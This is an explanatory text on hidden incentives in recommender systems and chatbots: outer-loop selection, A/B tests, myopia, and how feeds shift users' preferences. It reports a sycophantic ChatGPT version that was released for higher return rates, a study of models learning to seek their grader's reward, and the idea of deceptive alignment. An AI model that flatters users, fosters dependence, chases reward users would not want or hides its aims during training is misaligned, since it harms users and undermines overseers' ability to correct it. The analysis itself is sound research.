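Krueger and colleagues therefore built two *unit tests*, problems so small that a learner should easily pursue any incentive that training reveals to it.

In the first, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both average zero, so guessing zero minimizes the expected error at the current step. The second number has a variance of 1. The first number has a variance of σ² in the environment's hard state and is exactly zero in its easy state. If the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the next step will be easy. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step. This reduces the total expected error if σ² is above 0.25 and the objective includes the next step. A learner that minimizes only its current error should keep guessing zero.

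The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more on the current step, whatever happened on the previous one, so a myopic learner should defect. But cooperating adds 1 to the next reward, so a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Cooperating represents showing a headline that loses the feed a click today but makes the reader more profitable tomorrow, so the word doesn't imply good behavior here.

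Plain myopic learners behaved as they should and almost never acted on the incentive in either test. Krueger and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent for the predictions and REINFORCE with γ set to 0 for the dilemma. REINFORCE is a basic method that makes actions more likely the more reward they earn.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After every T steps, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards stayed the same, and each learner was still myopic between selections. With large populations, learners often failed both tests. Failures were also more common when selection was more frequent. The researchers had expected both patterns, since a large population is more likely to contain an unusually far-sighted learner and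 frequent selection gives that learner more chances to be copied.

### How the incentive comes back

One reason is that the outer loop can optimize reward over a longer horizon than the learners do. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the learner to maximize its total reward over the last T steps. Learners became more cooperative when T was greater than 1, but not when T was 1, which gave the outer loop the same one-step horizon as the learner.

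But population-based training led to cooperation even with T = 1, so a longer view can't be the whole explanation. The other mechanism relies on a correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before. Suppose a learner cooperates with probability p at every step. It gets 1 whenever it cooperated last time, pays 1/2 whenever it cooperates now, and always loses 1/2, so its average reward is

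p − p/2 − 1/2 = −(1 − p)/2

which rises with p. On any given step, a cooperative learner would earn more by defecting. It still tends to earn more than a habitual defector, because it is living off its own earlier cooperation. Population-based training compares whole learners, so it copies the cooperative one.

The same correlation can mislead a single learner without any outer loop. Q-learning, the algorithm in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, usually picks the action with the highest estimated value, which with γ = 0 is just the immediate reward. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But the learner tends to repeat its moves, so it mostly defects after defecting, which earns −1/2, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. Its estimates for the two actions can therefore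 end up almost equal.

In three of five runs, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. An occasional random defection earns 1/2 and makes defecting look better. But once the learner switches to defecting, each repeated defection earns −1/2, which lowers the estimated value of defecting, and the learner can return to cooperating. A designer who sets γ to 0 may therefore still get a system that gives up immediate reward for later reward.

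### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy benefits. Cooperating gives a learner no advantage over the others in the population, and its current reward no longer depends on its own previous action.

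In the unit tests, context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the level of the plain learners. It worked less well with small populations and very frequent selection. Ten learners with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It failed in the more complicated simulation of news recommendation. The method assumes that the environments don't affect each other, which is hard to guarantee when they are people who talk to one another.

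### Outer loops at work

OpenAI's choice of the April 2025 update is a documented example of an outer loop. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The company then ran an *A/B test*, giving different users different versions and comparing what they did. Users of a version called HH internally were more likely to return daily, according to four employees. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH flattered users too much and did too much to prolong conversations, but the company released it. OpenAI confirms that it did so because of positive signals from users in the test.

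Suppose two versions earn the same number of thumbs-ups, but 33% of users return the next day with one and 30% with the other. Training on single replies would not favor either version, but the A/B test would select the one with the higher return rate. That version may be more useful, or it may have made its users more dependent on it. Both effects raise the return rate, so the test selects for dependence as well as usefulness.

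This selection is far weaker than in the unit tests, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while population-based training selects throughout a run. But an A/B test on return visits works in the opposite way to context swapping. To learn which version brings people back, the company has to keep the same people on the same version for a while, so any habit a version creates improves its result. Commercial pressure can strengthen this kind of selection. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT sent employees a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

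Companies can also filter versions of a chatbot before any user sees them. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the heart model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in real heart reactions. Han and colleagues recommend using the score, along with checks on safety and accuracy, to decide which versions to release. They found retention much harder to predict, which is one reason to select on a short-term signal that correlates with it.

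Retraining on users' behavior forms another loop. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that the Chinese video company Kuaishou first trained with a reward model. Once the recommender was in full use, the company could train it on users' reactions to its own recommendations. In A/B tests, this raised the time users spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for the reward model. The gains are small, but the company can repeat the process with each new batch of reactions.

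A retrained feed can make the same mistake as the Q-learner. It shows football mostly to readers who have become more interested in it because of earlier football headlines. Football's click rate in the records is then higher than it would be among new readers, so the next version may show it more widely. Repeated retraining on whole-session predictions can also produce a feed that plans over the session, as in the YouTube case that Carroll and colleagues analyzed.

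A chatbot's memory, such as a stored user profile, carries the results of earlier conversations into the next one, much as the last move carries over in the prisoner's dilemma, but it gives the model no reward for what happens in later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed a persona also raised such agreement, even if the persona belonged to someone else, while a long neutral text slightly lowered it. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

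Extra agreement of this kind may simply be a side effect if there is no outer loop. When the company does select among versions of the chatbot, memory creates more effects that this selection can reward, because a version that flatters a user today can change what the same user brings to the chatbot tomorrow.

### A myopic objective and the policy it produces

Suppose a company avoids all of these problems by collecting ratings before any influence occurs and by not selecting chatbots on long-run results. Two chatbots give equally good answers, but whenever two endings to a reply would earn the same rating, the second chatbot picks the one that will make the user rely on that chatbot more next month. Training on single replies gives both chatbots the same reward, so it neither favors nor corrects the second one.

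Training would correct the second chatbot if its ratings fell. Its concern with next month can therefore survive only if acting on it doesn't lower ratings in the training episodes, or if the chatbot doesn't act on it during training. AI safety researchers worry especially about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with long-term aims behaves well in training so that its developers will deploy it without changing those aims.

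The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties that people call myopia: not thinking about the future, not valuing it, and choosing without regard to the effects of one's choices. A model can have one of these properties without the others. To predict the next move in a chess game, for example, a language model may have to think several moves ahead, even if it gets credit only for the next one.

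The essay also points out that pre-training is less short-sighted than "predict the next word" suggests. When a transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes a word, it can reuse calculations it made at earlier words. Training adjusts those earlier calculations to help with later predictions, even if this makes the model somewhat worse at predicting the word right after them. In informal experiments with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, blocking this adjustment did little harm to the smallest models and more to larger ones.

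Pre-training doesn't reward a model for making the text easier to predict, because people wrote the text beforehand and the model's predictions can't change it. That protection weakens once companies train on text that earlier models wrote or influenced.

A model might acquire a long-term aim that training doesn't reward through imitation, since pre-training text is full of people with long-term aims. The unit tests can't rule this out. In the prisoner's dilemma, the REINFORCE learner's policy is a single number, so it has no earlier dispositions that could carry over into training.

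The aim could also spread along with something that training does reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Like Shapira and colleagues' formula, the equation uses a covariance to track how common a trait becomes. In a toy experiment, the reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action, and some actions also had a trait that correlated with that quality. Training made the trait more common if the correlation was positive and rarer if it was negative. Training couldn't create the trait if no action had it to begin with.

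Hitchhiking may also explain an odd result from Yang and colleagues. One of their models, OLMo 3, agreed with users' stated opinions 82% of the time after preference training, then 94% of the time after reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check. But this explanation is a guess, because another model, Tülu 3, went through a similar stage and its rate rose by only 1.5 points.

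*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, gives more direct evidence that training can make a model attend to the reward itself. It tests whether a model is a *reward-seeker*, which does whatever it believes its grader rewards. If a model learns that graders like a certain style of code and starts writing it, it may be seeking the reward, or it may assume that users like the style too. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained models on invented documents in which the grader favors one thing and the users or developers favor another. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

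This suggests that a model can learn to pursue reward fairly generally, including reward its users wouldn't want it to pursue. The experiment doesn't show how far ahead the model seeks reward. A model that seeks reward only for the current reply is still myopic. It might flatter a user who is about to rate it, but it has no incentive to influence what the user wants next week. The results also come from one training run and from beliefs the researchers had implanted, and the conflict was over whom to please, not over changing anyone's preferences.

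The researchers note that their method isn't specific to reward-seeking. It could be adapted to longer horizons by teaching a model that one style of reply gets better ratings now and another brings users back next month, then checking which style the model uses.

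## Preference change that the objective ignores

A feed with no incentive to change its readers' preferences can still change them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* favors managing incentives because designers can then discourage a whole class of strategies at once, such as all those that rely on manipulating people's preferences, without having to identify each one. But it notes in a footnote that a behavior can still happen incidentally after the incentive for it is removed.

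Carey (2024) makes a similar point in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, in a chapter that extends *Agent Incentives*. All of a system's optimal policies may affect some variable in the same way, even if no path leads from that variable to the reward. The system then has no instrumental control incentive on the variable, but training it well still produces the effect.

### A change without a price

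A preference shift is incidental if J(π) − J(π, Θ_b), the reward that the system gains from it, is zero or negative. If the difference is negative, the shift lowers the policy's reward, but the policy gains enough elsewhere to make up for it. Suppose a session offers two chances for a click. A long article has a 60% chance of getting the first click but leaves the reader less interested in more news, which lowers the chance of the second from 30% to 20%. A short item has a 40% chance of getting the first click and leaves the chance of the second at 30%. The system chooses the article because it yields 0.8 expected clicks, compared with 0.7 for the short item, although the article would have yielded 0.9 if the reader's interest had not changed.

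If the difference is zero, the change is *unpriced*, meaning that the objective doesn't depend on it. Changes in later tastes are always unpriced when the episode is a single click that registers before tastes move. Training then gives the system no incentive to cause the change or avoid it.

Economists use the term *externality* for a similar idea: a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and that the price doesn't reflect. A factory that pays for coal but not for the damage from its smoke will produce more smoke than if it paid for both. The owner doesn't want the smoke, and would switch to a cleaner process if it were slightly cheaper. Similarly, a one-click objective leaves out effects on readers' later tastes, so a system optimizing it can change those tastes without being rewarded for the change.

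Unlike factory smoke, which usually harms people who aren't the factory's customers, the feed affects its own user. The company can also lose money if readers stop trusting the feed and click less, even though the objective used to train the feed did not include that loss.

The cost is also harder to measure, because the side effect changes the preferences that an economist would use to put a price on it. The factory's smoke doesn't usually make the neighbors like smoke, so an economist can ask them what they would pay for clean air. Bob, the man in Carroll and colleagues' conspiracy example, would pay to avoid the content before his conversion, but afterwards he would pay to keep it.

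### Haphazard and systematic side effects

Some side effects have no consistent direction. One reader sees a story about beekeeping and buys a hive, while another sees a recipe and takes up baking. Suppose each headline moves a reader's tastes one unit along a scale, with equal chances of either direction. After 1,000 headlines, a typical reader has moved about √1000, or 32 units, but the average over many readers is still close to zero. If each headline instead moves readers by an average of 0.1 units in the same direction, the expected movement is 100 units, and the readership as a whole shifts in that direction.

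Optimizing an objective that ignores users' later tastes can still shift those tastes systematically. The covariance formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy applies to any property of a system's outputs, such as how far a headline shifts the reader's later tastes in some direction. If headlines that earn more clicks also tend to shift tastes in that direction, the covariance is positive and tuning for clicks increases the average shift.

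For example, suppose half of an untuned feed's headlines are alarming, and each alarming headline makes the reader one unit more anxious over the following week. Calm headlines have a 20% chance of being clicked, and β, the strength of the optimization, is 10. If alarming headlines have a 30% chance, tuning raises their share from 50% to 73%, so the average headline adds 0.73 units of anxiety instead of 0.5. If both kinds are equally likely to be clicked, the share stays at 50%. If alarming headlines have only a 10% chance, their share falls to 27%. In all three cases, the objective ignores the reader's anxiety over the following week.

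Carey gives a similar example in which users prefer to click on persuasive videos even before the videos have persuaded anyone. A recommender that shows these videos to get immediate clicks will also persuade its users.

### The impact incentive

Carey defines the *impact incentive* to cover influence of this kind, whether or not it helps the system earn reward. The analyst chooses a baseline policy π′, a measure of distance δ and a threshold c. Let ε stand for the circumstances outside the system's control, such as the reader's mood and the day's events, and let X_π(ε) be the value that a variable X takes in those circumstances under policy π. There is an impact incentive on X if every optimal policy π has

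E[δ(X_π(ε), X_π′(ε))] > c

for some possible ε. An instrumental control incentive exists when changing X would change the reward. An impact incentive exists when choosing an optimal policy makes X different from what it would have been under the baseline.

In the alarming-headline example, X could be the reader's anxiety next week, and the baseline could be a feed that shows only calm headlines. If alarming headlines get more clicks, every optimal one-click policy shows them, and the reader ends up one unit more anxious than she would be under the baseline. With a threshold of half a unit, the feed has an impact incentive on her anxiety.

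A diagram allows an impact incentive on X if and only if directed paths lead from the decision to X and to a utility. The path to the utility doesn't have to go through X.

The proof covers three cases. If no path leads from the decision to X, all policies give X the same value, so the distance from the baseline is zero. If no path leads from the decision to a utility, all policies earn the same reward, so the baseline is optimal and its distance from itself is zero. If both paths exist, suppose the decision is either 0 or 1 and every variable along the two paths copies it. Only choosing 1 earns a reward of 1, and it also sets X to 1. A baseline that always chooses 0 leaves X at 0, so the distance is greater than zero.

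This test rarely rules out an impact incentive for a recommender. A recommender whose choices can't affect its reward has nothing to learn, so in practice the diagram allows an impact incentive on any taste that the recommendations can affect. Even when an episode is a single click, the diagram still contains both A_1 → θ_2 and A_1 → C_1 → R_1. To learn more, the analyst needs numerical values for the effects.

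Some incidental shifts happen without an impact incentive, because an impact incentive exists only when every optimal policy has the effect. If a habit-forming headline and a harmless one get equal clicks, a policy that always shows the harmless one is optimal, but the trained feed may still settle on the habit-forming one by chance. If the habit-forming headline gets even slightly more clicks, every policy that is optimal for a single click shows it, so there is an impact incentive.

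### When tastes and reward share information

The frozen user model that Everitt and colleagues suggested faces another objection besides the one from Kenton and colleagues. This other objection applies even if the model has the reader's tastes as a separate input and the company freezes that input.

In the two-day example, showing football today raises the chance of a football click tomorrow from 30% to 50%. The objection then runs as follows:

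1. A football headline makes the reader keener on football, and it also teaches her who the players are.
2. The company freezes only her tastes. What she knows about the players can still affect the predicted clicks.
3. In the records, the two changes always come together. Readers who saw the headline have both, and the others have neither.
4. The records therefore can't show which change causes the extra clicks. A model that attributes them to knowledge fits the records exactly as well as one that attributes them to tastes.
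5. If the model attributes them to knowledge, freezing her tastes changes none of its predictions, and the feed makes the same choice as before.

The feed then shows her football and makes her like it more, just as it would if it were rewarded for changing her tastes. But it has no instrumental control incentive on those tastes, because its objective doesn't depend on them.

The model may also split the credit between the two changes. If it attributes a share λ of the increase to knowledge, showing football today scores

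0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2λ

while showing astronomy scores 0.55. The feed chooses football whenever λ is above 0.25, and the records don't determine λ.

*Mutual information* measures how closely two variables are connected. For knowledge K and tastes θ, it is

I(K; θ) = H(θ) − H(θ | K)

where H(θ) is the uncertainty about the reader's tastes, in bits, and H(θ | K) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows K. If half the readers saw the football headline and both changes always come together, the mutual information is 1 bit, so K reveals everything about whether tastes changed. If K and θ were independent, the records would include readers who know the players but are no keener on football, and the company could compare them with the rest.

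In practice, the connection between knowledge and interest may be strong but imperfect. The few readers who have the knowledge but not the interest could be unusual, such as sports reporters who are bored with their jobs. A model that relies on them to predict what everyone else would do may behave oddly.

Information can also be shared in this way when the company doesn't freeze anything. In the alarming-headline example, clicks today and anxiety next week are connected because the same headlines cause both. An outsider who saw the feed show increasingly alarming headlines to increasingly anxious readers couldn't tell from this alone whether the reward depended on the anxiety.

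Everitt and colleagues accept that a variable can be at risk even without a control incentive on it, especially if it is statistically connected to the reward. They defend the concept as an account of what a system would influence to gain utility, and they added "instrumental" to its name to distinguish this from control as a side effect. The explainer *Incentives from a causal perspective* describes incentives as capturing "some key forces" that shape an agent's behavior, which leaves room for other forces.

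This reply clarifies the definition but doesn't answer the objection to the proposed remedy. Freezing readers' tastes was supposed to stop the feed from making the choice it would make if it were rewarded for changing them. If λ is high enough, the feed still makes that choice.

The remedy still works if λ is below 0.25, and the company could freeze the reader's knowledge as well. But each additional variable it freezes removes information the feed could use to predict clicks. The company could instead collect records that separate knowledge from tastes, for example by teaching some readers about the players without showing them football stories, though this would be expensive. Carey points out that the 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives one set of assumptions under which a company can work out the hypothetical clicks, by inferring users' hidden preferences from gradual changes in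 their behavior. Those assumptions may not hold on a particular platform.

### The same system in two diagrams

Whether an effect counts as a side effect can also depend on how the analyst draws the diagram. Carey gives an example, credited to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, of a Q-learner in an environment with two time steps. The learner's action affects the next state, which affects the reward.

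If the analyst treats the whole learner as an agent that maximizes the reward, the diagram has a path from the action through the next state to the utility, so it allows an instrumental control incentive on the next state.

The analyst could instead treat only the part of the learner that picks actions as the agent. This part maximizes q(s, d), the learned estimate of the reward that follows from taking action d in state s. The estimate depends only on s and d, so the diagram has no arrow to it from the next state, and the action's effect on that state counts as a side effect. But both diagrams describe the same physical system, and Carey notes that the system's influence on the next state may still be finely tuned to the objective.

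An analyst could draw either diagram for a video recommender that picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the session. The definition of an incidental shift avoids this ambiguity because J is the total reward over the training episode, which here is the session's total watch time. If that total would be lower had the user's preferences followed the baseline, the shift is incentivized, whichever part of the system the analyst calls the agent.

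### A broader meaning of "incentive"

Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition of an incentive, which includes side effects. It starts from the *natural reward evolution*, the probability distribution over the sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, … that the user would go through under the inaction policy. A policy *influences* the user's reward function if it leads to a different distribution. An objective creates *incentives for reward influence* if every policy that is optimal for it influences the user's reward function.

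For example, they imagine an objective that rewards a policy only for being random. Training then selects a policy that acts at random, regardless of how it affects the user. If random actions happen to move the user's preferences away from their natural course, the objective creates an incentive for reward influence by this definition. In the terms of *Agent Incentives*, the same effect is an accidental side effect, and there is no instrumental control incentive.

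Carroll and colleagues chose the broader definition because they doubt an assumption related to stability, that accidental influence is generally less harmful than influence the objective rewards. Their definition also addresses the practical question of whether successful optimization will change the user.

The broader definition resembles an impact incentive with inaction as the baseline, but it has no threshold, so even a tiny change in the probabilities counts. It also compares probabilities, while Carey's definition compares outcomes in the same circumstances. Suppose half of all readers move toward the politics of any columnist they read, while the other half move away. If a feed replaces a left-wing columnist with a right-wing one, everyone who would have moved left now moves right, and vice versa. A reader whose type is unknown still has a 50% chance of moving either way, so the change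 has no influence under the broader definition, even though it has an impact on every reader under Carey's.

Carey notes that experimenters can measure the probability distribution under each policy without knowing what would have happened to the same person under another policy. An A/B test could therefore detect influence as Carroll and colleagues define it, but comparing the overall results would miss the swap between the two groups of readers.

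### Clickbait

One of the examples in the 2024 paper shows how differently the two vocabularies can describe the same system. A recommender chooses between ordinary news and clickbait for a user who trusts it. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less engaged later. The following probabilities of a click are invented, but they fit this pattern:

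| | News | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|
| **Trusting user** | 30% | 50% |
| **Disillusioned user** | 15% | 10% |

If the episode is one click, training favors clickbait for a trusting user. Her trust falls only after the click, so the expected reward is 0.5 whether or not her trust falls. The difference J(π) − J(π, Θ_b) is therefore zero, which makes the loss of trust an incidental shift, and there is no instrumental control incentive on her later trust. But every optimal policy shows her clickbait, so there is an impact incentive when news is the baseline. Once she is disillusioned, news gets more clicks than clickbait, so the recommender switches to news, but she clicks on it half as often as she would have before.

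Carroll and colleagues also treat this as a case where influence is optimal with a horizon of one step. Read literally, however, their definition covers the user's states only up to the start of the last step. In a one-step episode, the only such state is θ₀, which no policy can change. The lost trust counts under the definition only if the analyst follows the user past the end of the episode, with the recommender making a new one-step choice each time.

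Over two clicks, the best plan is news and then clickbait, which scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Clickbait followed by news scores only 0.65. If the user became disillusioned before the second click, the clickbait would have a 10% chance of being clicked instead of 50%. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on her trust, which favors preserving it until the second click but not afterward.

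The table compares these cases with two earlier ones. The baseline is news for clickbait, inaction for Bob, and the harmless headline for the tie.

| Case | Instrumental control incentive | Impact incentive | Incentive for reward influence | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait, one click | No | Yes | Yes | Incidental |
| Clickbait, two clicks (trust before the second) | Yes, to preserve trust | No | No | None |
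| Bob, three steps | Yes, to convert him | Yes | Yes | Incentivized |
| Habit-forming and harmless headlines tied, one click | No | No | No | Incidental, if the feed happens to choose the habit-forming one |

For one-click clickbait, the statement "this recommender has no incentive to influence its users" is therefore true in the narrower vocabulary and false in the broader one. Over two clicks, the statement is false in the narrower vocabulary and true in the broader one. A company that makes this statement has to say which meaning it intends, or no one can tell what it is promising.

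The broader meaning and the impact incentive also depend on the baseline. Carroll and colleagues use news as the baseline because a recommender that ranks by upvotes would probably show it by default, and they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. If the default were clickbait, the user would lose her trust after the first default headline. Under either definition, her loss of trust would then not count as an effect of the one-click recommender, even though it would be showing her the same headline.

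The narrower meaning is more useful for choosing a remedy. Scoring every step by the user's original preferences can remove a reward for changing them, but there was no such reward in the one-click clickbait case. Carroll and colleagues find that, under this scoring, the optimal policy for a trusting user is to show clickbait at every step. In the invented numbers, each clickbait headline keeps scoring 0.5 because it is scored by the original preferences, when the user trusted the recommender, even though her real chance of clicking is only 10%. Scoring by the preferences she would have had under the inaction policy, which shows only news, leads to the same result because she would still have trusted the recommender.

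## A worked example: one user over twenty sessions

The clickbait example covered only one or two clicks, but tastes usually change over many sessions. A small model can show how they change over that longer period. Its numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

A user visits a feed twenty times. In each session the feed shows her one headline, on topic A or topic B. Each topic has a click probability, which stands for her taste for it, and a ceiling that this probability can approach but never pass. Whenever the feed shows a topic, she clicks or doesn't, and then the topic's click probability closes a tenth of the gap to its ceiling. Her taste for the other topic stays put. After n showings, a topic that started at p₀ with ceiling c has reached

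pₙ = c − (c − p₀) × 0.9ⁿ

The *myopic policy* maximizes the chance of a click in the current session, while the *planner* maximizes expected clicks over all twenty sessions. Both have access to the starting values, and the planner also has access to the rule and the ceilings.

### Case 1: the change costs clicks at first

Topic A starts at 0.55 with a ceiling of 0.60. Topic B starts at 0.50 with a ceiling of 0.90.

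The myopic policy shows A in the first session because the user's taste for A is 0.55 and their taste for B is 0.50. Seeing A slightly raises the user's taste for it and leaves their taste for B unchanged, so the policy shows A in every later session too. By the end, the user's taste for A has reached 0.594.

Showing B instead yields 0.05 fewer expected clicks in the first session and 0.015 fewer in the second. From the third session on, B yields more than A would have. Over four sessions, A is still slightly ahead, with 2.228 expected clicks to B's 2.224. Over five, B is ahead by 2.862 to 2.795.

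At least one of the best plans shows a single topic throughout. The total depends only on how often the feed shows each topic, and each showing of a topic adds more to the total than the one before. So if replacing one showing of A with B raises the total, replacing another raises it even more. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Disparity while Maximizing Reward*, prove this for *improving bandits*, a general class of problems in which an option gives a larger reward the more often someone chooses it. The best option depends on the horizon. Here, a planner looking up to four sessions ahead shows A, while one looking five or more sessions ahead shows B. Over twenty sessions, the planner raises the user's taste for B to 0.851.

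If the sessions never end, B is the better choice only when the discount factor γ is above 0.625.

A company could easily miss the clicks that the myopic policy loses. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) distinguishes *external regret*, which compares a system's choices with alternatives while holding the history fixed, from *policy regret*, which also counts how different choices would have changed later rewards. The myopic policy has no external regret, because A was the better headline each day, given the user's tastes that day. Its policy regret is 2.93 clicks after twenty sessions and grows by more than a quarter of a click each further session.

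Myopia prevents the investment in B whether B is conspiracy videos or science reporting that takes a few tries to enjoy.

The planner also has the advantage of knowing how the user's tastes will respond, which a real system would have to learn. Patil and colleagues show that no algorithm can do well on every improving bandit without knowing the reward curves in advance. With ten options, any such algorithm will collect at most a fifth of the best plan's reward on some curves. A platform can learn from many similar users, so its situation is usually better than this worst case.

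### Case 2: the change is free

If A's ceiling is raised to 0.90 and everything else stays the same, A starts ahead of B and would stay ahead after any equal number of showings, so both policies show A every time. The user's taste for A rises from 0.55 to 0.857, and the increase in each session is the same under both policies.

Only the planner is rewarded for this change. The baseline is a feed that shows nothing, which would leave the user's tastes at their starting values. The planner's expected total is 14.93 clicks, compared with 20 × 0.55 = 11 if her tastes had stayed at the baseline. The change adds 3.93 clicks to the planner's expected total, so it is an incentivized shift. For the myopic policy, which is rewarded only for the current click, the same shift is incidental.

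In case 1, as in the example of Bob from Carroll and colleagues, the change initially reduces clicks, here by 0.065 over the first two sessions. In case 2 it doesn't, because the headline that builds the more valuable taste is also the one she is more likely to click today. Shortening the horizon therefore makes no difference in case 2.

An even split is a useful comparison. Suppose the feed alternates between the topics, showing each ten times.

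| | Taste for A at the end | Taste for B at the end | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1, myopic policy (always A)** | 0.594 | 0.500 | 11.56 |
| **Case 1, planner (always B)** | 0.550 | 0.851 | 14.49 |
| **Case 2, both policies (always A)** | 0.857 | 0.500 | 14.93 |
| **Case 2, even split** | 0.778 | 0.761 | 13.12 |

Under the even split, the user becomes more interested in both topics and ends up almost equally interested in each, but the company gets 1.81 fewer clicks.

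The even split also changes her more. It raises her two tastes by a total of 0.489, compared with 0.307 when the feed shows only A, because the first few showings of a topic have the largest effect. A company that measured harm by total change would therefore prefer the one-topic feed. If the worry is that her interests become lopsided, the gap between her tastes is a better measure. That gap is 0.017 under the even split and 0.357 under the one-topic feed.

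### Scoring the plans with frozen preferences

To see whether the reward for changing tastes affects the planner's choice, we score its options again with the user's preferences frozen at their starting values. Twenty showings of A now score 20 × 0.55 = 11, and twenty of B score 20 × 0.50 = 10. The ceilings no longer matter, so these scores are the same in both cases.

In case 1 the planner's choice changes from B to A. In case 2 it stays A, even though 3.93 of the planner's expected clicks came from the change in tastes, so an incentive can be present without altering behavior. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's terms, the planner exploits user tampering only in case 1.

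The incentive in case 2 still matters because it could change behavior. If A's ceiling were below about 0.86 instead of 0.90, the planner would switch to B, while the myopic policy would keep showing A.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* recommends freezing preferences at their starting values only when they are unlikely to change much. Otherwise it favors scoring plans by the preferences the user would have had under a trusted default policy. Suppose the default is the even split, starting with A. In case 2, the planner still shows A every time. In case 1, it shows A for four sessions, then B for the remaining sixteen, because under the default her taste for B would have overtaken her taste for A by the fifth session.

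The new scoring removes the planner's incentive to raise her taste for B, but most of the shift remains. Sixteen showings raise her taste to 0.826, compared with 0.851 when the planner was rewarded for raising it.

### What the logs can't show

An auditor with complete records of what the feed showed in case 2 and what the user clicked could not tell which policy was running, even with records from a million such users. Both policies show the same headlines to a user whose tastes develop in the same way, so any sequence of clicks is equally likely under either. To tell them apart, the auditor would have to look at the training objective or find a situation in which the two policies act differently.

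Economists face the same problem when they try to infer how much people care about the future. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring and Daljord, 2018) starts from the known result that choices alone don't reveal a person's discount factor, because for any discount factor, some set of immediate payoffs would explain the same choices. To learn more, researchers look for something that changes future payoffs but not current ones. Chevalier and Goolsbee (2009) used the expected resale price of textbooks, which matters to student buyers only later. According to the survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), the study found strong evidence that students look ahead.

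The two cases in the model differ only in A's ceiling. The user's starting tastes are the same in both, so the immediate payoffs are too. A feed that shows A to users with a high ceiling for it and B to users with a low one is therefore accounting for payoffs in later sessions.

A feed that shows A to both kinds of user isn't necessarily myopic. A planner with a four-session horizon would do the same, as would one with any discount factor below 0.625. Abbring and Daljord similarly find that a comparison of this kind usually narrows the discount factor to a few possible values rather than one.

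Real logs may not show whether tastes changed. In the model, the feed always has the user's current click probabilities, so a rising click rate means a growing taste. On a real platform, the rate can also rise because the system has identified a taste the user already had.

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe an experiment on a short-video platform that briefly promoted videos of celebrities urging people to go to bed. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and the increase in engagement lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. The researchers argue that the system had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and that the campaign gave it the data to correct this. They support this with evidence on which users responded and how those users' feeds changed afterwards. Someone who saw only the rise in engagement might have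 concluded that the campaign gave people a new taste for celebrities.

### Does exposure raise interest?

The model assumes that seeing a topic makes the user like it more, which psychologists call the *mere exposure effect*. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) represent this effect with almost the same rule, moving a user's preferences a fixed fraction of the way toward whatever the system shows. Their simulations also set that fraction to a tenth. In one experiment they review, people saw pictures of invented products, and each additional exposure raised their ratings of a product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the exposure drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03 points.

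The effect also depends on how much people like something to begin with. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on unpleasant or very pleasant ones. The result for very pleasant smells fits the idea of a ceiling, but the result for unpleasant ones doesn't fit the model, in which a topic far below its ceiling gains the most from each showing. A user who dislikes football may still dislike it after repeated showings.

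Some evidence also counts against the assumption that the user's taste for the other topic stays the same. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, varied how often people saw an item and how often they saw the items around it. After seeing an item nine times, people liked it more if they had seen the other items less often. The absolute number of exposures had no significant effect in that experiment. If tastes for news topics work this way, the even split might raise neither taste, and a feed that shows only A would raise the taste for A partly by leaving out B.

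### Boredom and forgetting

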